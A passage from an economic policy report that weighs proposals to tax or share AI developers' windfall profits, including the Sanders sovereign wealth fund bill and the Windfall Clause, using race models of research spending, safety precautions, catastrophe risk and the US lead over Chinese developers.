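The initial levy takes no cash from the company, and a levy on existing shares can't undo research that the company has already paid for. Korinek and Lockwood accept that an unexpected, one-off tax on existing wealth would do less harm than a continuing tax on the normal return, but they think it impractical because it looks like expropriation and investors would fear another such tax. The levy also can't surprise the owners of companies that have yet to reach the $200 million threshold, who already know that it will tax them if they succeed and refund nothing if they fail.

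The larger problem comes when a company that has already paid the levy needs more money. Suppose it is worth $1,000 billion, owned half by the public and half by private owners. It raises $100 billion by selling new shares, which makes it worth $1,100 billion. The bill requires it to give the Treasury as many shares as it sells, so the public stake rises from $500 billion to $550 billion, although the public pays nothing. The new investors hold shares worth the $100 billion they paid, which leaves the earlier private owners with $450 billion, a loss of $50 billion.

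The private owners would agree to raise the $100 billion only if the company could use it very profitably. They pay the whole amount but get half of what it produces, so the project has to add at least $200 billion to the company's value. A project that turned $100 billion into $150 billion would benefit the country, but the private owners would lose $25 billion.

King describes a version of the cash-flow tax that applies to the dividends a company pays, less the money it raises by selling shares. To take half of a company's surplus, the rate on this base has to be 100%, because the tax then equals what the owners keep. At that rate, a company that raised $100 billion from investors would receive another $100 billion from the government. Under the Sanders bill, it would receive nothing and give away half of the proceeds. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presents this as an advantage in *Sanders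 Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, promising that if AI companies lose value, they will bear the losses rather than the government. Brown's tax is neutral because the government bears its share of any losses.

Companies could avoid some of the damage. The rule applies only to new shares, so if a company paid for the project from profits or with a loan, public and private owners would split both the cost and the gain. Any project worth more than $100 billion would then go ahead. This would be easier for profitable companies than for developers that lose money and have little collateral.

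The rule also covers shares that companies give their employees. If a company gave a researcher $10 million in shares, it would also have to give the Treasury $10 million in shares. A company short of cash might have no cheaper way to hire that researcher.

As the bill is worded, the public stake could grow beyond 50%, although American Action Forum describes it as permanently fixed at that level. Many companies issue shares to their staff and buy back a similar number from investors. Suppose the Treasury and private owners each hold 1 billion shares, and every year the company gives 20 million to staff and buys 20 million back from private owners. The Treasury still receives 20 million free shares each year, because buybacks don't reduce the number the company owes it. After ten years, the Treasury holds 1.2 billion shares and private owners hold 1 billion, so the public stake is about 55%,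 unless the fund has sold some of its shares.

Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, notes that the bill draws on the work of Bearer-Friend and Polcz. Their own proposal, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, is milder: a single levy that would not give the government control. They warn that even a low rate would eventually give it control if the government charged the levy every year. If later share sales diluted the public's stake like any other owner's, a $100 billion project would again need to add only $100 billion.

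Even so, they don't claim that research would be unaffected. They expect the levy to reduce investment in AI by diluting investors' holdings, and they think public directors might delay some kinds of development. They consider both effects small compared with the harm AI is already doing. They also suspect that investors would stay enthusiastic about AI despite the levy, though they call any such prediction speculative.

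In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Baker proposes replacing the ordinary corporate income tax with a transfer of shares. Every company, in AI or not, would give the government non-voting shares in proportion to the tax rate, so a 25% tax would mean 25% of the shares. The public would get the same dividends and buyback terms as other owners. Baker mainly wants to stop tax avoidance and keep politicians out of boardrooms, but his design is also fairly close to a cash-flow tax. The government would collect only when a company paid money out, so profits reinvested in research would go untaxed for as long as they stayed there.

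Baker leaves open what happens when a company sells new shares. If the company had to keep the public stake at 25%, a $100 billion project would need to add about $133 billion in value for investors to break even. That would deter investment, though less than the Sanders bill would, and the plan would also abolish a tax that companies already pay. Because it would apply to every industry, it would give investors no new reason to move their money out of AI.

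### Whether a public fund would reinvest

If a transfer drives private money out of AI research, a public fund could in principle put money back. The Sanders fund would struggle to do so, because it would start with shares and no cash. For dividends to cover the fund's yearly payout of 5%, or $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private owners would hold the same kinds of shares and receive the other half. Much of that money could otherwise have gone into research.

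The fund could also sell shares or borrow against them, as LPE Project mentions. Selling $350 billion of shares a year would compete with the developers' own share sales for investors' money. Borrowing would spare the developers for a while but leave the public in debt.

The bill reserves the payouts for cash payments to the public and for needs such as health care, education and housing. It doesn't provide for buying new shares in AI companies, and it forbids using the fund to rescue a failing one. Little of the money would therefore return to AI research.

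Korinek and Lockwood's model supports reinvesting much more. In it, an owner of advanced AI who cared only about human welfare would spend a fixed fraction of its resources on people each year and reinvest the rest in AI. That fraction depends on how strongly people prefer having things now rather than later, and is usually estimated at about 4% a year. It rises to about 11% if AI capital grows by 20% a year and people are less willing to wait for the benefits. Sanders's 5% is within this range, but the 95% his fund would keep consists of existing shares, so it gives developers no new money. The model also assumes that AI already owns all the capital, which makes it a poor guide to what a fund should do while companies are still racing.

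Whether reinvestment makes up for lost private funding depends on what the fund buys. If it buys existing shares, the money goes to their previous owners. In his CEPR column, Baker fears that tens or even hundreds of billions of public dollars would push up share prices and give AI billionaires a chance to cash out. Higher prices would let developers raise money more cheaply by selling new shares, but they would not have to spend it on research. If the fund buys new shares, the developer gets the cash. That would let a company fund good projects it couldn't otherwise raise the money for, but it would add little for one that private investors were already willing to fund.

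Cash alone also can't restore an incentive that a levy has weakened. In the model, a 20% levy with no deductions cuts research from $25 billion to $16 billion. Restoring the lost research would cost $9 billion and raise expected winnings by $10 billion, of which the firm would keep $8 billion and the government $2 billion. The firm won't spend $9 billion to gain $8 billion, even with money from a fund, if the fund expects a full market return. But if the fund contributed $1.5 billion on condition that the firm did the extra research, both would gain.

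A fund could fix the problem that new shares cause under the Sanders bill in the same way. If it paid $50 billion for its half of a $100 billion share issue, the project would again need to add only $100 billion to the company's value. Governments do buy stakes with public money; the Trump administration made 30 investment deals worth $27 billion between January 2025 and July 2026, some of them share purchases, according to Fortune (2026). But $50 billion is a seventh of what Sanders wants to pay out each year, so doing this for even a few large developers would leave the fund with much less for the public.

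## The case that sharing the prize slows the race, and that this is a gain

This report has so far treated less research as a loss, which is right when an extra dollar produces knowledge that nobody would otherwise have. But developers in a race also spend money to get the same knowledge slightly sooner than a rival, and they may skip safety work for the same reason. Supporters of the third view think a transfer that makes winning less valuable would discourage both and leave society better off.

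### Spending to beat a rival

Economists first made this argument about patent races, in which only the first inventor profits. Glenn Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, showed that competing firms can each invest more than is best for society, even when the prize equals the invention's full value, because each ignores how much its work duplicates its rivals'. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition can push research faster than its benefits justify. A firm counts the whole prize as its gain, even though a rival would have won much the same prize a little later.

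In the simplest contest, two equal firms compete for $100 billion, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of their total research spending. If they spend *x* and *y* billion dollars, the first firm's expected profit, in billions, is 100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. Spending one more billion adds about 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² billion to its expected winnings, and the firm stops when that gain falls to $1 billion. Equal firms spend equal amounts, so they stop when 100/(4*x*) = 1. Each spends $25 billion, a quarter of the prize.

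Each firm then wins half the time, as it would if both had spent $1 billion. More competitors make this worse, because total spending with *n* firms is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize. Four firms spend a total of $75 billion, and ten spend $90 billion.

A 20% levy on the prize, with no deduction for research, leaves the winner with $80 billion. Each firm now spends $20 billion, a fifth less than before, and still wins half the time. Expected profit falls from $25 billion to $20 billion per firm, so the two firms lose $10 billion between them, while the public gains $20 billion. The other $10 billion of the public's gain is money the firms no longer spend on research.

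The lone developer in the earlier model cut its research by 36% under the same levy. The fall is smaller here because only relative spending matters. When both firms cut back, each remaining dollar buys a bigger edge over the rival, which gives both a reason to keep spending.

Saving the $10 billion is a pure gain only if the research would have produced nothing except an edge over rivals. Research usually also makes an invention better or brings it forward, and customers get part of that benefit. If an extra $1 billion of research gave customers $3 billion worth of better medicines, society would want more of it, however much duplication the race involved. So although patent-race theory shows that firms can do too much research, it can't show whether AI developers do.

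### Trading safety for speed

The case is stronger if racing is dangerous as well as wasteful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers get ahead by skimping on precautions. Each developer has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster is equally bad for everyone.

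A developer values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

When developers know each other's capabilities, the runner-up's incentive to overtake limits how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader's capability is higher by Δ and it chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of winning safely. If it stays behind, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. It therefore stays behind as long as *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition, so the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2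 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

With two developers, the average disaster risk over all possible leads is *k* − *k*²/3, where *k* is enmity divided by the maximum capability (and is at most 1). If enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 2, *k* is 0.25 and the risk is about 23%. All of this risk comes from races where the lead is less than 0.5. In the other 56% of cases, the winner takes every precaution.

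Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger increases when developers know about their rivals. With the same enmity and maximum capability, their formulas give a risk of about 19% if each developer knows only its own capability, and zero if it doesn't know even that. A developer has less reason to take risks to win if it can't tell whether the race is close.

### Adding a pledge

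Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge to this model. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Donation enmity, *d*, measures how little the developers value the donation: at 0 it is worth as much to them as their own profit, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. If the AI is safe, the payoffs are:

Winner: (1 − τ) + τ(1 − *d*) = 1 − τ*d*

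Loser: (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *d*)

The donation appears in both lines because the loser values it as much as the winner does. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from *e* to (1 − τ)*e*. Dividing this gap by the winner's payoff gives the effective enmity, (1 − τ)*e*/(1 − τ*d*), which replaces *e* in the safety formula.

If firms pledge half the prize and donation enmity is 0.2, winning is worth 0.9 and losing 0.65. Effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28, so a winner with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety of 0.72 instead of 0.4. Across all races, disaster risk falls from about 23% to 13%. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.58 to 0.67 despite the pledge, because a disaster, which would leave the firms with nothing, is less likely.

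The table uses the same equations for other pledges. Firms gain from joining when the payoff is above 0.58.

| Share of prize pledged | Disaster risk if donation enmity is 0.2 | Expected payoff | Disaster risk if donation enmity is 0.6 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.59 | 22% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 13% | 0.67 | 17% | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0% | 0.40 |

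A 10% pledge, roughly what a firm earning $5 trillion would owe under the Windfall Clause, barely changes the risk. The large effects come from pledges far above anything O'Keefe and colleagues proposed.

Bova and colleagues assume that the pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so each firm compares everyone joining with no one joining. Two firms would pledge the whole prize if their donation enmity was no higher than about 0.4. The limit rises to 0.54 with three firms and 0.67 with five. A crowded race is so dangerous without a pledge that firms would sign even if they liked the donation less than a rival's victory.

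Firms might also sign after they learn who is ahead. At a donation enmity of 0.2, a leader ahead by 0.2 would do best if everyone pledged about 65% of the prize. Its safety would rise from 0.4 to 1, and its payoff from 0.40 to 0.87. But a leader ahead by 0.5 or more is already safe and would only lose by giving money away. Leads are that large in 56% of races in the two-firm example, which is hard to reconcile with Bova and colleagues' conclusion that firms rarely want to withdraw once they know each other's capabilities. The pledge would therefore have to bind firms before they knew who was ahead.

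The main limitation of this model is that capability is fixed. A developer can't improve its score by doing more research, so a pledge can't make it do less. The race slows only in the sense that the winner takes more precautions. The model supports the claim that sharing the prize makes developers more careful, but it can't be used to show how sharing affects their research budgets.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. So a transfer that took money from every developer would delay AGI, but might make its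 arrival safer or more dangerous.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to measure how much the prize speeds up the race. Gan models the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses a constant share of its computing power to make its models more capable, another 5% for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do.

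A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all developers. Slowing down affects the risk of catastrophe in two opposite ways. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends longer at each level, with a dangerous system in use. In most of Gan's cases, the added knowledge reduces risk more than the longer exposure raises it.

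If there is no catastrophe, every developer has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize over that rival by 2.5. In the main case there are three developers and the prize is worth 3*B*, so the prize makes up half of the industry's final value.

If one of these developers delays by a month, its expected payoff falls by about 0.25% because the money arrives later, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning fall. The industry becomes safer, but by only a third as much as if all three had waited. The developer therefore accepts the delay only if a month's wait by all three would reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks over time, by at least 3 × 0.0275, or about 0.083. A common rule that slowed everyone equally would not change their odds of winning, so a reduction of 0.0025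 would be enough, which is 1/33 of what a racing developer requires.

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but only a quarter of industry value depends on winning | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Same, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
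| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Catastrophe is more likely in the race than under the common rule because developers compete for the prize and because each ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others. Removing the competition first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If developers first take full account of the danger from their own research, the probability drops to 33% while they still compete, and ending the competition then closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the benefit of waiting is also easier to tempt with a prize.

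These numbers come from a scenario, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers use half of their computing power for capability research, then chose the strength of competition that produces that share. So the model shows how strong the competition must be if developers race that fast despite so much danger, but it can't show that they are racing mainly for the prize.

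The result weakens if AI is less dangerous. With a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, competition explains 44% of the gap on average. If that probability is below about 12%, developers would use more than half of their computing power for research even without a prize, to get their money sooner. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe are 5% to 10%. Those estimates are for AI in general and not for a full-speed race, for which the probability should be higher. Still, someone who thought the race carried a 10% risk couldn't use this model to argue for a smaller prize.

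Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it leaves the pressure to race unchanged. If the audits pushed every developer to use 25% of its computing power for safety, developers would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. If only one developer slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would reduce their research only to 35%, and the probability would still be 57%.

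Publishing every discovery immediately would work as well as a common rule, because nobody could get ahead, but in practice developers would withhold some findings and foreign rivals would read the rest. A common rule that delayed the end of the period by no more than a year would leave the probability at 47%, about the same as it would be if the share of industry value that depends on winning were halved.

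The common rule postpones the most capable systems by more than four years, and Gan counts only the cost to developers, not what customers lose by waiting. People who would have benefited from medicines discovered in those years might see the delay differently, though they would also have to survive the race to benefit.

### Which transfers make winning matter less

Gan doesn't model a tax, but separating the prize from the ordinary business suggests how one would work. Every developer is worth *B* if it loses and 4*B* if it wins. A flat tax would reduce both values by the same proportion, so winning would still be worth four times as much as losing and the developers would race just as fast. A levy on only the extra 3*B* would reduce that ratio. It would have to take two thirds of the prize to get from the first row of the table to the second. A 20% levy would do much less. Interpolation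 between Gan's cases suggests that it would reduce capability research from 50% to about a third of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%.

The pledge model leads to a similar conclusion. If developers see no value in what the government does with the money, donation enmity is 1 and effective enmity stays at *e*, however large the levy. This is partly because the loser's payoff also depends on the winner's profit, so the levy reduces both payoffs. If the loser's 0.5 came instead from its own business, which the levy left alone, a 20% levy would cut the winner's payoff to 0.8 and effective enmity to about 0.38. Disaster risk would then fall from 23% to 18%, even if developers still saw no value in the government's spending.

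Progressive rates can also slow a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances steadily. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. If safety advances at a rate *g*, where 1 is a firm's top speed, and the risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two limits:

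- Below a risk of (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- Above a risk of (1 − *g*)α, racing at full speed regardless of the danger is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the limits, the firms may settle into both racing or both keeping to the safe pace. Both would prefer the safe pace, but neither gains by slowing down alone if it expects the other to keep racing.

A flat levy on all profit affects neither α nor β, so it changes nothing. A levy whose rate rises with profit, so that a firm that doubles its profit keeps only 74% more, reduces both by a fifth. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.8. At a risk of 0.9, this levy rules out the endless race. At 0.45, it makes a safe pace possible, but the firms could still race, so a smaller prize can allow cooperation without ensuring it.

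*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, models how far two firms push a dangerous technology before they stop for good. In one example, the firms divide a market according to whose technology is better. Making market shares half as sensitive to a technological lead lowers the furthest point the firms can reach from about 3.5 to 2.5 on the model's scale. Again, only proportional gains matter, so a flat levy would have no effect, and a transfer slows these firms only if it takes a larger share from the one that pulls ahead.

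### Owning part of a rival

Firms also care less about beating a rival when they own part of it. In the simple contest, suppose each firm values a dollar of its rival's profit at 20 cents. Winning the $100 billion is then worth only $80 billion more than losing it, so each firm spends $20 billion instead of $25 billion. A 20% levy would cut spending by the same amount, but here the firms keep the whole prize, so each firm's expected profit rises from $25 billion to $30 billion.

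The effect can go the other way when firms learn from each other's research. Ángel López and Xavier Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, studied firms that do research to lower their costs and partly share the same owners. When little knowledge leaks to rivals, shared ownership reduces research, because a firm's success mostly harms companies that its owners also hold. But when a lot leaks, shared ownership increases research, because the owners also profit when rivals use it. AI developers keep their best methods secret, but some knowledge still leaks because researchers change jobs and rivals can study released models.

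Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic while developing competing models. If Google valued a dollar of Anthropic's profit at 10 cents and Anthropic cared only about itself, Google would spend about $22.4 billion in the simple contest and Anthropic $24.9 billion. Total research would fall by about 5%, mostly at Google. But both investors also put new money into Anthropic, which it could spend on research and computing power. Their investments may therefore have intensified the race, even if they gave Amazon and Google less reason to beat Anthropic.

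A public fund that owned part of every developer would have the same reason to discourage racing, but it could do so only with enough votes. Baker's non-voting shares would give it no say. Under the Sanders bill, the fund would own half of each company. If managers gave equal weight to the fund and to private owners who held shares in only one company, they would count a dollar of a rival's profit as 50 cents. In the simple contest, research would fall by half, to $12.5 billion per firm. With the 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed, managers would count that dollar as less than one cent, so research would barely change.

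The fund might not use its votes this way, because its directors would also have to answer to politicians who wanted large dividends or a national lead in AI. An owner that discouraged competition in research might discourage competition on price as well.

### The conflict with neutrality

In the simple contest, a transfer can't both leave research unchanged and slow the race. If the government combines the 20% levy with a refund of 20% of research costs, as a cash-flow tax does, each firm's expected profit becomes 0.8 × [100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*]. As with the lone developer, spending doesn't change, and here it stays at $25 billion per firm.

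The firms expect $20 billion each with or without the refund, but the public gets $20 billion without it and only $10 billion with it. The difference pays for research that the firms would otherwise have cut. The refund may be worth the money if that research produces something customers want, but if it only helps the firms beat each other, the neutral tax subsidises waste. Someone who supports a transfer because it wouldn't reduce research therefore can't also claim that it ends wasteful spending.

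The same conflict affects the choice of a profit threshold. A threshold stops a tax from being neutral, but it helps if the tax is meant to slow the race, because only the winner pays.

A government could avoid part of the conflict, because developers gain speed by sacrificing safety as well as by spending money. It could refund research costs, which would keep budgets the same, and spend the proceeds on something every developer valued, whoever won. In Bova and colleagues' model, that would make losing less painful and the winner more careful. The refund wouldn't undo this, because developers would get it whether they won or lost. But if developers thought the government's spending was worthless, the race would be as expensive and dangerous as before.

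## The case that a transfer hands the race to rivals or makes it more dangerous

A smaller prize makes a race less intense if it is smaller for every developer, and the models that support this conclusion apply the same levy or pledge to all of them. In practice, a pledge binds only the firms that sign it, and a country can tax only the companies within its jurisdiction. The fourth view starts with the developers that the levy or pledge doesn't cover.

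### Rivals that owe nothing

In the same contest, two equal firms compete for $100 billion and each firm's chance of winning is its share of total research spending, but now only one firm owes the 20% levy. If the covered firm spends *x* billion dollars and its rival *y* billion, each firm's next $1 billion of spending adds 80*y*/(*x* + *y*)² billion to the covered firm's expected winnings and 100*x*/(*x* + *y*)² billion to the rival's. Each firm stops when its gain falls to $1 billion, so 80*y* = 100*x*, and the covered firm spends four fifths as much as its rival. It spends about $19.8 billion and the rival about $24.7 billion, compared with $25 billion each without the levy. The covered firm's chance of winning drops from 50% to 44%, and its expected profit from $25 billion to $15.8 billion. The rival's expected profit rises to $30.9 billion.

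The rival spends slightly less than before, since a weaker opponent is easier to beat, and total research falls by 11%. A one-sided levy therefore still slows this race, but it makes the exempt firm the favourite. How much that matters depends on how much the firms differ in safety. If the covered firm's AI would be safe 90% of the time and the rival's only 50%, the chance of disaster rises from 30% to 32%.

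The covered firm does much worse against a crowd of exempt rivals:

| Firms in the race, one of them covered | Covered firm's chance of winning, before and after the levy | Total research, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50%, 44% | $50 billion, $44.4 billion |
| 3 | 33%, 23% | $66.7 billion, $61.5 billion |
| 5 | 20%, 5% | $80 billion, $76.2 billion |
| 6 | 17%, 0% | $83.3 billion, $80 billion |

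In the race of six, the five exempt firms together spend $80 billion. The covered firm's first $1 billion would give it about a 1-in-80 chance of winning $80 billion, which is only just enough to break even, so it drops out. Research hardly falls, and the public collects nothing because the remaining firms are exempt.

O'Keefe and colleagues hope that signing the Windfall Clause would also save a firm money, because many researchers prefer a responsible employer. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. In the contest, the covered firm gets back to even odds if its research costs 20% less than its rival's. If staff made up half of its research budget, a 38% saving on wages would cut the total by 19%, which is almost enough. But a good reputation wouldn't reduce what the firm pays for chips, and sought-after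 AI researchers seem very unlikely to accept a pay cut that large.

### Whether investors would leave

A signatory may also find it harder to raise money. One objection that O'Keefe and colleagues list to their own clause is that investors would rather back a developer that keeps all its profits, so the more public-spirited firm may lose the race. As a remedy, they proposed paying the donation in shares instead of cash. The firm could then sell new investors preferred shares, whose claim on the windfall would come ahead of the charities'.

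Larks, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who had spent five years as an equity analyst, thought the worry that the clause would deter investors was credible, and that changing the type of security used to pay it was a mostly useless remedy. Paying in shares changes little, because a firm that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling shares, and a firm that owes shares can hand them over and buy back $1 billion worth of others. Changing the seniority of the claim doesn't help either, because seniority decides who gets paid first in a bankruptcy, and a bankrupt firm has no windfall to donate. Investors are deterred by how much the clause takes when the firm succeeds. An investment is worth the present value of the cash it will return, so if the clause takes a fixed share of that cash, no choice of securities will restore the lost value.

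Larks did find one way to protect new investors, which is to exempt all shares sold after signing. Suppose a firm with 80 shares signs a clause with a top rate of 50% and then sells 10 more. The clause applies to 80 of the 90 shares, so it can take at most 50% × 80/90, or 44.4%, of profits. But a young firm could use the exemption to escape the clause almost completely. Its founders could sign early, then raise several rounds of venture capital and pay staff in exempt shares until the covered shares make up about 1% of the company. They could then sell some new shares and use the money to buy back the covered ones.

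The reply to Larks, based on later feedback, was that a signatory should probably issue a special class of shares on the day it signs and put them in a trust. These would rank behind every other share, so they would be worth very little at first and a great deal after a windfall. That would make the promise harder to break, because the trust would already own its claim. It doesn't answer the point about value, though. Other investors would lose whatever the trust gained, and they would pay less for the firm's shares from the start. (Larks also noted that technology investors have a curious habit of ignoring dilution, so for a while they might not notice.)

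Bova and colleagues' pledge would remove the disadvantage because it binds nobody until every competitor has signed. The first firm to sign therefore risks nothing. They take this condition from assurance contracts, in which people promise money to a project and pay only if enough others promise too. In the contest, the levy would cover both firms or neither, so the odds would stay at 50%.

This condition gives every developer a veto. One lab that refuses to sign can stop the clause from taking effect, and so can a start-up that enters the race after everyone else has signed. The condition also gives firms no reason to sign, because both firms in the contest earn less when the levy covers them both. Real developers would sign only if they believed that their race was dangerous and that a pledge would make it safer.

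An American tax could cover every American developer without their consent. The exempt rivals would then be foreign, and in practice mostly Chinese.

### How far behind the foreign rivals are

Citing China, President Trump rejects calls to slow AI down and says that "whoever wins AI wins", Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. But the United States does have some room to slow down. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months.

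Estimates for 2026 differ by method and by month. In May the US government's AI testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the best Chinese model so far, about eight months behind, and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that an independent index showed a steady gap instead. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In September Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI had earlier put the open-weight lag at four months.

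Since then the Chinese developers seem to have slipped. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the same index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag could reach nine months.

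By a rough calculation, a levy might use up such a lead within a few years. Suppose an American developer is seven months ahead and cuts its research spending by 21%, like the covered firm in the two-firm contest. If progress were proportional to spending, the developer would lose about 2.5 months of its lead each year, and the lead would last just under three years. If progress grew with the square root of spending, it would lose 1.3 months a year, and the lead would last about five years. A four-month lead would last about a year and a half in the first case and three years in the second.

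These figures may be too pessimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the follower keeps its pace when the leader slows. American security agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on it. To the extent that they do, a slower leader gives them less to copy, and the gap closes more slowly.

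Money doesn't seem to be the main thing Chinese developers lack, though investors could send them more. Two of them, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, raised over $1 billion in Hong Kong in January, and MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day. The executives in The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* blamed China's lag on limited computing power and American export controls. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If each developer's chance of winning were proportional to its spending, a developer that outspent its rival ten to one would win 91% of the time, and 89% of the time after cutting its budget by a fifth.

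But even a small movement of capital would be large by Chinese standards. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026). If 1% of that went to Chinese developers, they would receive nearly three times what Zhipu and MiniMax raised. Export controls would make it hard for them to buy advanced chips with the money, but if the controls fail, the argument about capital flight becomes much stronger.

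Researchers look even less likely to leave. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still did. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for trying out new ideas. Even if a transfer cut American salaries by a fifth, they would still be more than six times Chinese salaries.

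Chinese developers may also keep going even if the prize shrinks. Most of them give their models away, and Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that this openness keeps them close to the frontier even though they lack computing power. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were open-weight. Yet closed developers took 96% of the revenue there in mid-2025. A developer that accepts so little revenue has no windfall to tax, and a smaller prize probably won't discourage it.

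Money and staff can move far more easily between American companies, which have the same chips and comparable salaries. So the fear of losing investors to exempt rivals is most convincing when only some American developers sign a pledge.

### A shorter lead

The leader may use its lead for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants developers to slow down so that safety work can keep up, but writes that America's lead over China limits how far democracies can slow. A transfer that delayed the leader by two months would take away time it could have used for testing.

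In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winner's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety of 0.8. If a transfer takes money from the leader during the race and halves its lead, safety falls to 0.4.

A pledge also reduces enmity, which has the opposite effect. In Bova and colleagues' version, pledging half the prize to moderately popular causes (a donation enmity of 0.2) lowers effective enmity to 0.278.

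| Transfer | Lead | Effective enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Taken during the race, for spending the developers think worthless | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Half the prize pledged, but paying it shortens the lead | 0.2 | 0.278 | 0.72 | 28% |
| Half the prize pledged and paid after the race | 0.4 | 0.278 | 1 | 0% |

So even this generous pledge makes the race more dangerous if it halves the leader's lead. It makes the race safer only if the leader keeps at least 56% of its lead. A 10% pledge to the same causes lowers effective enmity much less, to 0.46, and makes the race more dangerous if the leader loses more than about 8% of its lead. If the developers see no value in the spending, any loss of lead increases the danger.

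The halving is an assumption, because the model doesn't include spending and so can't be used to calculate how much lead a given sum buys. The effect also depends on who pays. A levy with a high threshold falls on the most profitable company, which may not be the leader. In late 2026, it would have fallen on Alphabet before Anthropic, although Anthropic had the best public model. Taking research money from a pursuer lengthens the lead, and if the lead in the example grew from 0.4 to 0.5, the winner would take every precaution.

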